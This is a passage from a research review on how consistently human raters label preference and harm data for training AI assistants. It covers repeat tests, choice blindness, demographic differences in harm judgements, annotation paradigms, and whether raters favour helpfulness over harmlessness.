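Reward model scores tend to understate these disagreements. Zhang and colleagues tested Skywork, a large reward model, on MultiPref. When raters agreed on a winner, the model gave the higher-scoring answer an average 84% chance of winning. When most raters called the pair a tie, the figure was still 76%.

### What an overall rate of 73% can hide

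If conflict pairs make up 17% of a project's comparisons, and raters agree on 58% of them and 76% of the rest, the overall rate is

0.83 × 0.76 + 0.17 × 0.58 ≈ 0.73.

A second calculation turns agreement into compliance. If two raters each follow the priority rule with probability p, independently of each other, and a is their agreement rate on conflict pairs, then

a = p² + (1 − p)², which gives p = ½ (1 + √(2a − 1)).

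This calculation uses the solution in which raters mostly follow the rule. If two raters agree on 73% of conflict pairs, each follows the rule on 84% of them, as in the earlier example. If they agree on 58%, each follows the rule on 70% and violates it on nearly a third.

The next table puts the two calculations together. In each row the overall rate is 73% and conflict pairs are 17% of the total.

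| Agreement on other comparisons | Agreement on conflict pairs | How often each rater follows the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 88% | 93% |
| 73% | 73% | 84% |
| 76% | 58% | 70% |
| 80% | 39% | No solution |

Agreement on ordinary comparisons is the second-best-known quantity, but varying it by ten points changes the calculated agreement on conflict pairs by almost fifty points. The last row has no solution because two raters with the same p always agree at least half the time. A rate of 39% would mean the raters lean in opposite directions, for example because one puts truthfulness first and the other usually picks the more helpful answer.

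The 17% is an assumption, and the real share depends on the prompts. A dataset of requests for poems will have few conflict pairs, while one that researchers built to provoke harmful answers will have many.

The formula for p makes further assumptions, and each can fail.

- It treats the two raters as equally reliable. One who follows the rule 95% of the time and one who follows it 76% of the time also agree on 73% of pairs. The average hardly changes, but a project would want to know which rater is which.
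- It treats all conflict pairs as equally hard. If 40% are so clear that everyone follows the rule, raters need to agree on only 55% of the rest to reach 73%. Average compliance is then 79%.
- It assumes that raters don't share a blind spot. Suppose a fifth of the pairs contain a falsehood that sounds right, and each rater follows the rule on only 16% of these and on 84% of the others. Agreement is still 73%, but compliance drops to 70%.
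- It allows only two verdicts, and assumes that the rule makes exactly one of them correct. Ties and exceptions that call for judgement break these assumptions.

So 84% is probably an optimistic estimate. Differences in skill between raters raise the average by about a point, but differences in difficulty between items and mistakes that raters share can lower it by much more.

### Judging the same pair twice

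Comparing how often raters agree with themselves on a repeat test with how often they agree with each other shows how much of their disagreement comes from individual inconsistency. Suppose one rater would choose the harmless answer in a pair 90% of the time and another would choose it 60% of the time. If each judges the pair twice, the first has an 82% chance (0.9² + 0.1²) of giving the same verdict both times and the second has a 52% chance, for an average of 67%. They agree with each other 58% of the time.

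The 9-point gap is the square of the difference between the two raters' inclinations, 0.3². This holds for any pair of raters choosing between two verdicts, as long as they don't rely on memory of their first judgement when they make the second. If raters agree with themselves no more often than with one another, they all waver to the same degree, and better instructions about priorities may not be what they need. If they agree with themselves much more often, they have settled but different views, or different readings of the rule.

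*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes one of the few repeat tests of preferences between chatbot answers. Participants compared two answers to a question they had once asked ChatGPT. Only one answer drew on personal information about them. Three days later, ten participants judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

Participants preferred the same answer both times in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%). They stuck with their first choice 74% of the time (34 of 46) when they had called it "much better" and 59% of the time (17 of 29) when they had called it "slightly better". Some of the other 24 second verdicts may have been "about the same" rather than reversals, since the scale allowed it. If all 24 were reversals, the formula above implies that a participant's choice matched a settled preference about 80% of the time.

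The 68% figure looks low because these people were judging answers to their own questions, using information about their own lives, and nobody knows their preferences better. But the sample is tiny. Even if all 75 comparisons were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 57% to 77%, and with only ten people the real uncertainty is greater. The difference between "much better" and "slightly better" verdicts could be chance, though the researchers took it seriously enough to test their reward model only on "much better" pairs. The instructions also gave no priority rule and asked only which answer participants would prefer to receive.

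Raters can be far more consistent on other tasks. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters used a five-point scale to score how similar two texts were. After a long delay, they saw some pairs again with the order reversed, and no score changed by more than one point. However, similarity is easier to judge than quality, and a one-point change on a preference scale can turn a slight preference into a tie.

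*Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) measured how often raters agreed with one another and with themselves when giving separate ratings of an AI system's answers. Agreement between raters was fairly modest on some qualities, which the researchers attributed to ambiguity or subjectivity. But the repeat test used only five questions, so changing one verdict lowers a rater's self-agreement from 100% to 80%. Only a very large difference between the two kinds of agreement would show up in a test that small.

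### Failing to notice a swap

Research on choice blindness uses a different sort of test, which checks whether people notice that an experimenter has replaced the thing they chose. In the original experiments, people picked the more attractive of two faces and then explained their choice while looking at the other face. Most did not notice that the faces had been switched.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tried this with 50 people on Prolific, a site for hiring research participants. Each saw 20 pairs of answers from a public dataset by the AI company Anthropic and selected the better answer in each. After half of the choices, a new page showed one answer under a heading that identified it as the participant's selection, and asked why they had selected it. For each participant, four of these pages showed the answer they had rejected. The pages did not show the other answer or indicate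 whether the participant had chosen A or B.

Participants objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went undetected. Thirty-nine of the 50 participants objected to none. One participant chose an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. When the page then showed the other answer, which wrongly stated that Lucifer is a planet, the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

The raters' written reasons suggest something more complicated than a lack of real preferences. Wu had language models compare each reason with both answers, then checked the results.

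| What the reason referred to | Share of the 200 swaps |
|---|---|
| Nothing specific ("Good response. I like it") | 35.5% |
| The answer the participant had really chosen | 34.5% |
| The swapped answer on the page | 21.0% |
| The swap itself | 9.0% |

In about a third of cases, participants did not object but gave a reason that fitted their real choice. They clearly defended the answer they had rejected in only a fifth of cases. Some may have noticed a swap and kept quiet. In a questionnaire afterwards, nine people who had not objected to any swap described the swapping.

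A repeat test shows raters both answers again and asks for a fresh choice. Wu's test hid one answer and asked for a reason, so noticing the swap depended on memory, attention and willingness to contradict the page. A rater could pick the same answer every time and still miss the swap, because the two texts were alike or because they trusted the website. A rater could also notice every swap and choose differently a month later. The result doesn't mean that 91% of labels are wrong, since an ordinary rating project records the choice that the rater made. Wu lists the stability of preferences over time as a question for future work.

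The result bears more on raters' explanations than on their choices. A company might ask raters to explain each verdict to check that they applied the priority rule. But if raters can plausibly defend an answer they rejected, a good explanation is weak evidence that they followed the rule when choosing. The same doubt applies to the reasons collected for HelpSteer2-Preference.

Wu's participants also agreed with the labels already in Anthropic's dataset only 56.1% of the time, when chance would give 50%. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports about 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers. The disagreement between Wu's participants and the dataset reflects noise in both sets of labels as well as differences between the tasks. Anthropic had collected some of its labels by asking about helpfulness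 and others by asking about harm, whereas Wu's participants simply picked the better answer. On a conflict pair, the helpfulness and harm questions can have different correct answers.

### Similar prompts, different scores

Few datasets contain exact repeats, so Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues looked for near-repeats in two existing datasets (*Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, 2026). In PRISM, people scored chatbot answers on a 100-point scale during their own conversations. In PluriHarms, 100 raters scored how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100. The researchers used a language model to find prompts with similar meanings that the same person had rated, and counted scores that differed by 15 points or more as inconsistent.

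By this count, 36% of the PluriHarms pairs were inconsistent. For PRISM the figure was 20% in the main analysis but 55% in a robustness check that included many more pairs, so the rate depends heavily on which pairs are counted. PRISM also contained some true repeats, in which the same person scored the same model's identical answer to the same prompt more than once. The researchers examined 44 of these cases in which the scores differed by at least 15 points. One person gave a chatbot's polite reply to "Hello" a 10, a 50 and a 100. The researchers selected these cases for their inconsistency, so the cases can't be used to estimate how often such swings happen.

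The PluriHarms analysis has a clearer design, with seven pairs of similar prompts. The researchers judged three pairs to be equivalent, with the same request in different words, so a consistent rater should give both prompts similar scores. In the other four pairs, one prompt was more harmful than the other, and the rater's scores should reflect that difference.

Of the 281 pairs of scores given to equivalent prompts, 71% were within 15 points of each other and 17% were more than 30 points apart. The share more than 30 points apart varied widely by topic. It was 5% for two harmless questions about executives at the bank Goldman Sachs, 22% for two questions about finding weaknesses in software, and 24% for two requests about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems. One rater gave one of the reactor requests 100 and the other 0.

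The reactor prompts may not be as equivalent as the researchers thought. One is about how to override controls and ignore alarms, and the other is about how to maximize power while suppressing automatic shutdown. Raters as a group scored the second 15 points lower, perhaps because "maximize power output" sounds like ordinary engineering. If so, this is a systematic error that many raters share rather than random inconsistency, and a rule that puts harmlessness first would carry that error into the labels.

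On the non-equivalent pairs, raters scored the less harmful prompt at least 15 points higher in 8% of 392 cases. One rater, for example, gave 100 to a prompt about children tormenting a cat and 6 to a more graphic version. The main text and an appendix define "consistent" differently for these pairs, but both use the same definition of the wrong direction, so the 8% figure is safer to use. That figure comes from four pairs of prompts and depends on one researcher's opinion of which prompt in each pair was worse.

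Ghafouri and colleagues then gave each rater an inconsistency ratio. They grouped the prompts into themes such as privacy or self-harm, calculated how much a rater's scores varied within a theme, and divided this by how much the same rater's scores varied within random sets of prompts. A ratio near 1 means that the rater's scores vary as much within a theme as across prompts in general, and most raters had ratios below 1.

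Raters with high ratios were more lenient. The less consistent half gave prompts harm scores 13 points lower on average, and the correlation between a rater's ratio and average harm score was −0.65. If this reflects carelessness, careless raters bias the group towards calling things harmless rather than cancelling one another out, which favours the more helpful answer in a conflict pair.

But a high ratio doesn't necessarily mean a rater was careless, because some prompts within a theme are worse than others. A rater who gives 95 to every prompt about drugs will have a lower ratio than one who distinguishes between a question about safe doses and a request for a recipe. The first rater will also have a higher average score. Some of the link between inconsistency and leniency may therefore come from how the ratio is calculated.

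The most noticed finding is that removing highly inconsistent raters flips the majority harm verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The researchers repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and called the prompt harmful if most of them scored it above 50. They compared draws from all the raters with draws from the more consistent half and from the less consistent half. An appendix reports that 17 verdicts flipped with only the consistent raters and 11 with only the inconsistent ones. The total, 28, would be 18.6% of about 150 prompts. If the figure comes from this total, removing the inconsistent raters by itself flipped only about 11% of verdicts.

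## Why do raters disagree about what counts as harmful?

Raters can follow the same rule that puts harmlessness first and still choose different answers, because the rule takes effect only when a rater sees harm. Suppose a user asks how to lose weight quickly. One answer recommends a strict week-long fast, and the other suggests smaller portions and regular walks. A rater who thinks the fast is dangerous must choose the second answer, but one who sees nothing wrong with it finds the answers equally harmless, moves on to helpfulness, and may choose the fast because it does what the user asked.

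The labels alone don't show whether a rater disobeyed the rule or missed the harm. As calculated earlier, two raters who each follow the rule on 70% of conflict pairs agree on 58% of them. They would agree just as often if both always followed the rule but each independently noticed the harm in the more helpful answer only 70% of the time.

Much of the evidence comes from DICES, which Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) describe in *DICES Dataset*. In its main part, 123 people in the United States each rated the same 350 conversations, in which somebody had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. In one, a person wrote "let's look for the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully replied that it would be there when they got back. Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023) report in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* that 61 of 104 raters called this reply unsafe, 35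 called it safe and the rest were unsure.

In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) sort disagreements about what counts as harmful into three sources and give a separate remedy for each. These sources roughly match the error, ambiguity and subjectivity that Harvey and colleagues distinguish.

- **Operational failures**, such as misunderstanding the task, call for better training and quality control.
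- **Policy ambiguity** calls for clearer wording.
- **Value pluralism**, meaning different views about what is harmful, requires developers to decide how to take those views into account.

The last two often overlap. A ban on "offensive language" doesn't settle whether a history lesson may quote a slur, and whoever clarifies the ban has to take a side.

### Working out a rater's rules from the labels

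Developers could ask raters why they chose a label, but explanations take time and, as the choice-blindness experiment showed, can be unreliable. Oesterling and colleagues instead infer each rater's implicit rules from the labels. For DICES, they did this in four steps.

1. They built a list of things in a conversation that might bear on safety, with the help of a language model. It includes topics, such as false factual claims, and behaviour, such as the chatbot asking a follow-up question.
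2. A language model marked which items on the list appear in each conversation. The list should contain only facts, so it records that somebody mentions a weapon but not whether the mention is harmful.
3. For each rater, they fitted a short set of rules that predicts the rater's labels. The rules have the form "unsafe if A and B are both present, or if C is". A conversation counts as safe unless a rule applies.
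4. They fitted rules to the safety experts' labels in the same way and looked for rules that a rater had and the experts lacked.

The researchers first tested the method on language models acting as raters. When they told one copy of GPT-4o to treat weapons as safe and another to treat drugs as safe, the fitted rules captured this difference. Across five language models and two datasets, rules of this form predicted 71% to 83% of the labels. People may be harder to model, and each person in the DICES dataset supplied only 350 labels, so a rule can be based on only a few conversations.

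The comparison in the last step also finds only disagreements where a rater was stricter than the experts. It looks for rules that the experts lack, and those rules can only make a conversation unsafe. In most of the disagreements in DICES, the experts were stricter. Aroyo and colleagues report that the experts' label differed from the raters' majority label on 34% of the conversations. The experts alone said "unsafe" on 30%, and the raters alone did on 4%. The patterns that Oesterling and colleagues found don't explain why raters overlook harm, which is the kind of disagreement that most weakens a harmlessness-first rule.

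### Judging the wrong text

DICES raters saw a whole conversation and had to judge the chatbot's last reply, which was highlighted. Oesterling and colleagues found that some raters systematically chose "unsafe" when the *user* had written something harmful, even if the chatbot had replied safely. The researchers classify this as a misunderstanding of the task.

The instructions may also have caused some of the disagreement. According to Aroyo and colleagues, raters were asked whether "the conversation" contained harmful content, and a rater who took this literally would have counted the user's messages too. Some raters were also careless. The reanalysis used all 43,050 labels, including those from 19 people whom the DICES team had excluded for poor work, such as rushing or giving every conversation the same label.

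The way DICES combines answers magnifies small errors. Raters answered 16 questions about topics such as harmful content, bias and misinformation, and a single "yes" made the overall verdict "unsafe". A rater who wrongly answered "yes" to 2% of questions at random would call 28% of safe conversations unsafe (1 − 0.98¹⁶).

Judging the user's message can produce very different labels from judging the answer. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) covers 41,944 pairs of prompts and answers, of which 1,535 (under 4%) were harmful. Labels for the prompt often disagreed with labels for the whole exchange, mostly because a model had answered a malicious prompt safely.

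Judging the prompt instead of the reply makes raters too strict when they label one reply at a time, but it can make them too lenient when they compare two. Both replies respond to the same prompt, so a rater who makes this mistake will find them equally harmful. The rater will then choose between them on helpfulness, and may prefer the reply that complies with a dangerous request over the one that refuses.

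### Gaps in the policy

Oesterling and colleagues attribute two other patterns to ambiguity in the policy, which did not clearly cover certain replies. Some raters answered "unsafe" when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user, apparently because they saw this as tacit acceptance. Others objected when the chatbot asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic, which can invite the user to continue. The experts labelled such replies safe.

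A single sentence in the guidelines can settle some questions of this sort. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a safety test for Southeast Asian languages and cultures, has raters label an answer safe if it refuses the request. The DICES raters would still be unsure about a change of subject, which is not quite a refusal. The SEA-SafeguardBench raters agreed well on "safe" and "harmful" but much less on a third label, "sensitive". The project also used "sensitive" as the fallback when no label had a majority, so some of the low agreement comes from that rule. Agreement was lower for answers than for prompts, which is a problem for priority rules because they apply to answers.

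Raters often disagree about borderline items even when their views are close. For *Paved with True Intents* (2026), raters labelled prompts that a strong safety classifier had got wrong. Kappa was 0.55, and 27.5% of the prompts changed between safe and harmful when they were labelled again. Raters who disagreed usually differed by only one step on the scale, but a step from "uncertain safe" to "uncertain harmful" changes the overall label from safe to harmful. The researchers chose hard cases, so the rate for ordinary prompts is probably lower.

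Guidelines may also fail to specify who would be harmed. Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025), in *Just a strange pic*, had 637 people rate how harmful they found AI-generated images and how harmful others would find them. Raters consistently gave higher scores for harm to others. A rater who sees only the word "harmful" could answer either question. In their comments, raters also gave reasons outside the official categories, including fear and distorted faces. One image showed a sleeping man covered in red paint, and most of the reasons raters gave for finding it harmful were about violence, because the paint looked like blood. But raters commented on only about 17% of the images they rated, and a third of raters never commented, so these reasons may not be typical of all raters.

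### Is the fact present, or is the rule broken?

The form of the question also affects how much harm raters report. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, wrote four simple codes: a dress code, a school meal policy, a rule about dogs in apartment buildings, and guidelines for online comments. Each code banned three features, such as high sugar content in a meal.

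One group of crowdworkers, who didn't know about the code, saw an image or a comment and said whether each feature was present. If they reported any banned feature, the researchers counted a violation. A second group read the code and said whether the item broke it. Each code had 2,000 items, and 20 people from each group judged every item.

The second group found fewer violations under all four codes, although the two methods should logically give the same result. The average gap was less than 8 percentage points for clothes and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. The second group also reported 11 of the 12 banned features less often. In a further test, people knew what the judgement was for, such as whether clothes were suitable for an office, but not the rule. They still gave different answers from the group that judged violations.

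Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when they judge a violation because a wrong finding of guilt, unlike a wrong answer about a fact, may hurt somebody. Models trained on the factual answers predicted too many violations and lost as much accuracy as if 20% to 40% of their training labels had been noise.

This effect matters for any project that infers a verdict on harm from narrower questions. DICES, for example, counts a reply as unsafe if any of its questions gets a "yes". If the effect applies to chatbot replies, asking the raters directly whether each reply was unsafe would have produced even fewer "unsafe" verdicts, and the raters were already more lenient than the experts. OpenAI replaced its general harm question with narrower ones for InstructGPT, and combining the answers to those would not recover the general verdict either. A rater who gives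 both answers in a pair the benefit of the doubt will see no harm in either and choose the more helpful one.

It is uncertain how far the effect extends to chatbots. It was weakest for online comments, the only text in the experiment, where just 3.5% of items received significantly different labels under the two methods. A chatbot's answer also has no owner for a rater to feel sorry for. But one of the biggest gaps between the methods was for school meals, where the rater isn't accusing anyone in particular.

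### Do different groups see different harms?

Raters split partly along racial lines over the lynching-tree reply. Homan and colleagues report that 70% of the 23 Black raters called it unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 White raters. They suggest that the history of racist violence against Black Americans explains the difference. Because the groups are small, a 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 7 to 60 percentage points. The researchers also picked this conversation as an illustration.

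The full analysis covers 252 raters in the United States and India and 1,340 conversations. Raters' characteristics affected their ratings in combination. For example, the effect of ethnicity depended on gender, particularly for South Asian and East Asian women. Every ethnic group gave more "unsafe" ratings to more harmful conversations, but Indigenous and South Asian raters were especially sensitive to the degree of harm. Only ten raters identified as Indigenous, which is very few to support a conclusion about a whole population.

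Raters from the same group still disagree with one another, and how much they appear to disagree depends on the statistic used. Aroyo and colleagues found that Latino raters agreed with one another most on a standard reliability measure, but White raters agreed most when the measure was the share of raters who gave the most popular answer.

Oesterling and colleagues also fitted rules to the majority verdict of each demographic group. In one conversation, a user argued that the Earth is flat, and the chatbot responded kindly before asking whether the user had seen Mount Everest. Millennials tended to call this unsafe, but older raters were more likely to accept it. In another, the chatbot suggested tea for a cough, which college-educated raters labelled unsafe and less educated raters labelled safe. For most groups, some rules identified conversations that the group considered unsafe but the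 overall majority did not, and a majority vote would remove those objections from the training data.

The researchers warn against using these patterns to predict what any individual will think, and they do not claim that group membership causes the differences. The method shows what raters disagree about but not why. Two groups may have different values, or they may share values but make different guesses about the risk.

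Raters' traits predict very little about the harm scores they give. For *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) collected the harm scores that Ghafouri and colleagues later checked for consistency, and asked the raters about their demographics, values, empathy and experience of online abuse. These traits explained about 2% of the variation in scores, or 7% when the analysis included combinations of traits. Features of the prompts explained 27%. Some of the remaining variation is the inconsistency that Ghafouri and colleagues measured.

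Raters as a group gave higher scores to prompts involving immediate, tangible dangers, such as harm to children, than to prompts involving psychological or social harm. OpenAI's definition of harm for InstructGPT covered physical, psychological and social harm alike. If raters elsewhere share this tendency, they will apply such a definition unevenly, but that won't lower their agreement with one another. Li and colleagues found the most disagreement among prompts of medium to high harm, such as a question about which objects the academic literature on self-harm mentions most often.

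People from a targeted group don't always see more harm than outsiders do. *ModelCitizens* (2025) compared toxicity ratings by members of the group that a text was about with ratings by outsiders. Outsiders rated content about Asian people as less toxic than group members did, but rated content about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women as more toxic.

Raters' attitudes to the particular text predict their ratings more reliably. In *Who and What?* (2026), only two rater characteristics predicted toxicity ratings in every split of the data: whether the rater was fine with seeing the post, and whether the rater thought a site should remove it. These attitudes are so close to the toxicity rating that they hardly explain it, but the finding suggests that a company would learn more from asking raters about specific examples than from recording their age and ethnicity.

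### The same ranking, different thresholds

Shared experience doesn't guarantee agreement either. In *DisaBench*, Kim, Tanase and Mallon (2026) studied harm to disabled people using four raters who had personal experience of disability and expertise in fields such as accessibility. The raters scored the harmfulness of 175 prompts from 1 to 5. They then judged 525 answers from three language models as harmful or safe, with two raters per answer.

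For the prompts, the raters ranked the twelve categories of harm almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.99, but their median scores ranged from 2 to 4. Each rater tended to give the highest scores to categories close to their own experience. As with the lenient and harsh raters earlier, these differences in scoring matter under a rule with a threshold, or one like OpenAI's, with an exception for answers that are only "slightly" less harmless.

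Agreement on the answers averaged a kappa of 0.31. Kappa was only 0.09 for answers that pity or glorify disabled people and 0.18 for "erasure", meaning answers that ignore a disability where it is relevant. Agreement was highest on physical harm and stereotyping. In one example of physical harm, a model's advice on how a blind person can cook an egg included touching the hot pan.

The raters disagreed on 143 of the 525 answers (27%). Both chose "harmful" for about 67 and "safe" for about 315, so agreement by category is 48% on "harmful" and 82% on "safe". A fifth person settled the disputes and labelled 57 of the 143 harmful, so nearly half of the harmful labels in the final data (57 of 124) depend on one person's decision. That person had expertise in testing AI systems for failures but no experience of disability, and flagged fewer of the subtle harms.

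Kim and colleagues conclude that raters disagreed about pity and erasure because disabled people themselves dispute these norms, not because the guidelines were vague. They argue that raters using the same guidelines agreed on clear-cut harms. This is only weak evidence, since guidelines that are precise about burns can still be vague about pity. Pity and erasure also had only about 30 answers each, so changing a few verdicts would noticeably alter the kappas. Professional training may not remove such disputes, since psychiatrists also disagree with each other, as a later section describes.

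### When is disagreement an error?

Whether a disagreement is an error depends on what raters are asked to do. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish two approaches. Under a *prescriptive* approach, raters apply the one view set out in the guidelines, whatever they personally think, so disagreement means that a rater misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines were inadequate. Under a *descriptive* approach, raters are asked for their own views, and disagreement may be what the project is meant to measure. Raters can still make mistakes, but these are hard to tell from unusual opinions.

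They tested the difference by having three groups of 20 people label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

| What the group received | Agreement rate | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| A question about whether they personally felt the post was hateful | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| A question about whether it met the criteria for hate speech, with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| The same question about criteria, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

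The short definition did not help. People who received it seemed to fall back on their own opinions, and they disagreed about much the same posts as the first group. This should worry any company whose guidelines rank harmlessness first but define it in a sentence or two. The first group's kappa was very low, yet its agreement rate was close to the 73% that InstructGPT's training raters reached, though the tasks differ.

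Raters agreed much more when they had detailed guidelines, but they could agree even if the guidelines were wrong about which posts are hateful. As Röttger and colleagues acknowledge, even long guidelines leave gaps that raters must fill with their own judgement, and someone has to choose which view the guidelines adopt.

In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) gives three possible reasons why a developer should pay attention to raters' judgements. Raters may *extend* the designers' own judgement to cases the designers have no time for. They may provide *evidence*, either about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they may have *authority* to decide, as a representative sample of the public. How a developer should treat the 35 people who called the lynching-tree reply safe depends on which reason applies.

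| Role of the raters | When a "safe" verdict is an error |
|---|---|
| Extension of the designers | When the designers would have said "unsafe" |
| Evidence about facts | When the reply really is harmful, whatever the designers think |
| Evidence about a community's views | When it misreports what the rater or the community thinks |
| Authority | Never, if the view of harm is a reasonable one, because the group's decision settles the matter |

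Testing raters against the designers' own labels makes sense if the raters' job is to apply the designers' judgement on their behalf. High agreement between raters is a good sign in that case, and also when raters report on facts. Neither check is appropriate when raters represent a community or exercise authority, and a company that removes those raters for disagreeing throws away the information it set out to collect.

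Coyne places InstructGPT in the first group, because OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences and they selected raters who agreed with them. He counts Anthropic's 2022 assistant as a case of evidence, because Anthropic mostly let its crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves. On that reading, the 63% agreement between its crowdworkers and its researchers doesn't mean the crowdworkers were wrong 37% of the time.

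Many guidelines leave unclear whose standard raters should apply. OpenAI told its raters to make sure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Coyne thinks a rater could take this to mean by the company's standard, the rater's own or the community's. If raters choose differently, the labels will mix several standards, and he suggests this may partly explain why agreement is so often low. Nobody has yet tested this by telling otherwise similar groups of raters to apply different standards to the same conflict pairs.

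Coyne recommends collecting judgements on each quality separately and choosing the raters' role to suit the quality. For example, developers need evidence about facts to judge whether a medicine dose is correct, but evidence about a community's standards to judge whether a song lyric is offensive. They must still decide what to do when the qualities conflict, and Coyne notes that the designers, well-informed raters or a representative group could make that decision.

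A written priority rule lets the designers decide which criterion comes first, but it may leave raters to decide what is harmful. Suppose 100 raters all put harmlessness first. Sixty of them think the more helpful of two answers is harmful and choose the other. The remaining 40 see no harm in either answer and choose the more helpful one. If the designers define harm and agree with the 60, the other 40 broke the priority rule, but if each rater's own view of harm counts, no one did.

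## When qualities conflict, do raters drift toward helpfulness?

"Drift" can mean either a steady lean, where raters choose the more helpful answer more often than the rule allows, or a lean that grows over time. There is indirect evidence for a steady lean, mostly where the more helpful answer contains a mistake that is hard to see. Nobody seems to have measured whether the lean grows.

InstructGPT's training labels don't count as evidence for either claim, since OpenAI told those raters to favour helpfulness.

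A drift toward helpfulness is also easy to confuse with carelessness. If the rule puts truthfulness first, the only way to break it on a conflict pair is to choose the more helpful answer, so even a rater who makes random mistakes will seem to favour helpfulness. Comparing error rates under this rule and its opposite would distinguish the two. Suppose one rater errs on 15% of conflict pairs under either rule, while another breaks a truthfulness-first rule on 25% of pairs and a helpfulness-first rule on only 5%. Both average 15%, but only the second favours helpfulness. OpenAI gave its raters both rules at different stages, but it did not publish how often they broke either.

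### How raters settled conflicts in two datasets

Buyl and colleagues tried to infer raters' priorities from their choices in two publicly available safety datasets, the harmlessness part of Anthropic's data and Peking University's PKU-SafeRLHF. They used 21 short principles from the Collective Constitutional AI project, such as "be helpful", "avoid harm" and "reject cruelty". For each pair of answers, they asked GPT-4o which answer, if either, followed each principle better. They counted a pair as in conflict if GPT-4o chose different answers for at least two principles.

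They then calculated what they call **principle supremacy**, the share of conflicts between two principles in which the rater chose the answer that the first principle favours. If "avoid harm" and "be helpful" favour different answers on 200 pairs, and raters choose the less harmful answer on 150, the supremacy of "avoid harm" over "be helpful" is 75%, and the reverse is 25%. A principle is *absolute* if raters follow it in every conflict with every other principle, as they should follow the top quality under a strict order.

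With 21 principles there are 210 such pairings, so Buyl and colleagues summarize them by fitting one **priority weight** to each principle. The formula has the same form as the Bradley–Terry model, with principles in place of answers:

P(the rater sides with principle c over principle d) = σ(w_c − w_d).

If "avoid harm" beats "be helpful" 75% of the time, their weights differ by ln(0.75 / 0.25), or about 1.1. If "be helpful" beats "be obedient" 60% of the time, their weights differ by about 0.4, and the model predicts that "avoid harm" will beat "be obedient" 82% of the time. Real choices rarely match such predictions exactly, so the fitting procedure finds the weights that best match all the pairs at once. Pairs that often conflict have more influence on the result.

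About 15% to 20% of answer pairs were in conflict. In the harmlessness part of Anthropic's data, "reject conspiracy theories", "avoid racism and sexism" and "reject cruelty" had the highest weights, while "be helpful", "be obedient" and "protect free speech" were near the bottom, though no principle was absolute. This ranking is the opposite of a drift toward helpfulness, but Anthropic collected these labels by asking about harm, so raters who simply answered the question would produce much the same ranking.

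PKU-SafeRLHF allows a better comparison because it includes an overall preference as well as separate ratings for helpfulness and safety. Buyl and colleagues ranked the principles by weight for each kind of label and measured the discrepancy between rankings, which is roughly the share of principle pairs that two rankings put in opposite orders. The overall-preference ranking differed from the helpfulness ranking by 25.6% (about 54 of the 210 pairs) and from the safety ranking by 32.1% (about 67 pairs). Buyl and colleagues take this as a sign that raters prioritized helpfulness more when they had to give a single verdict.

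The difference is uncertain. The standard errors are 4.3 and 3.9 points, so if the two estimates were independent, the gap of 6.5 points would have a standard error of 5.8. They aren't independent, because both use the same overall preferences, but Buyl and colleagues report no test of the gap. Another of their measures points the other way. When none of the principles conflicted and at least one favoured an answer, overall preferences went against the principles 14.4% of the time, compared with 14.0% for safety ratings and 20.0% for helpfulness ratings.

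All these figures depend on GPT-4o's judgement of which answer is more helpful or less cruel. The raters had never seen the 21 principles, so their choices can show what they prioritized but not whether they disobeyed. Buyl and colleagues note that some developers set a fixed order of principles, but they did not study departures from such an order. Several principles also overlap. A racist answer may break five of them, and if the rater rejects it, all five get credit for the decision, including any the rater never thought about.

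### Mistakes that take effort to find

Raters can tell whether an answer addresses the question just by reading it, but they may have to look up a date to know that it is wrong. Raters in a hurry could therefore favour helpfulness without deciding that it matters more.

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had one group of Prolific crowdworkers score 900 texts, including news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, from 1 to 5 by whatever standards they thought important. A different group marked which of ten kinds of error each text contained. The researchers then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the overall score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most, while factual errors and misrepresentations of the request had much less effect.

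The small effect of factual errors could mean that the people giving scores noticed the errors and thought them minor, or that they didn't notice them. Only the first explanation would show what they value. The second is at least plausible, since the crowdworkers who looked for errors agreed much more about refusals (a Gwet's AC1 of 0.94) than about facts (0.64).

In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues gave language models a hidden instruction to write in either a cautious and uncertain style or an authoritative and persuasive one. Crowdworkers again marked errors, and the researchers carefully checked a sample themselves. The table leaves out answers that refused the request.

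| Style of answer | Crowdworkers found a factual error in | Researchers found one in |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction about style | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers found the most errors in the assertive answers, where the crowdworkers marked the fewest. Even if every error the crowdworkers marked was real, they found only about 57% of the errors in cautious answers, 21% in ordinary ones and 9% in assertive ones.

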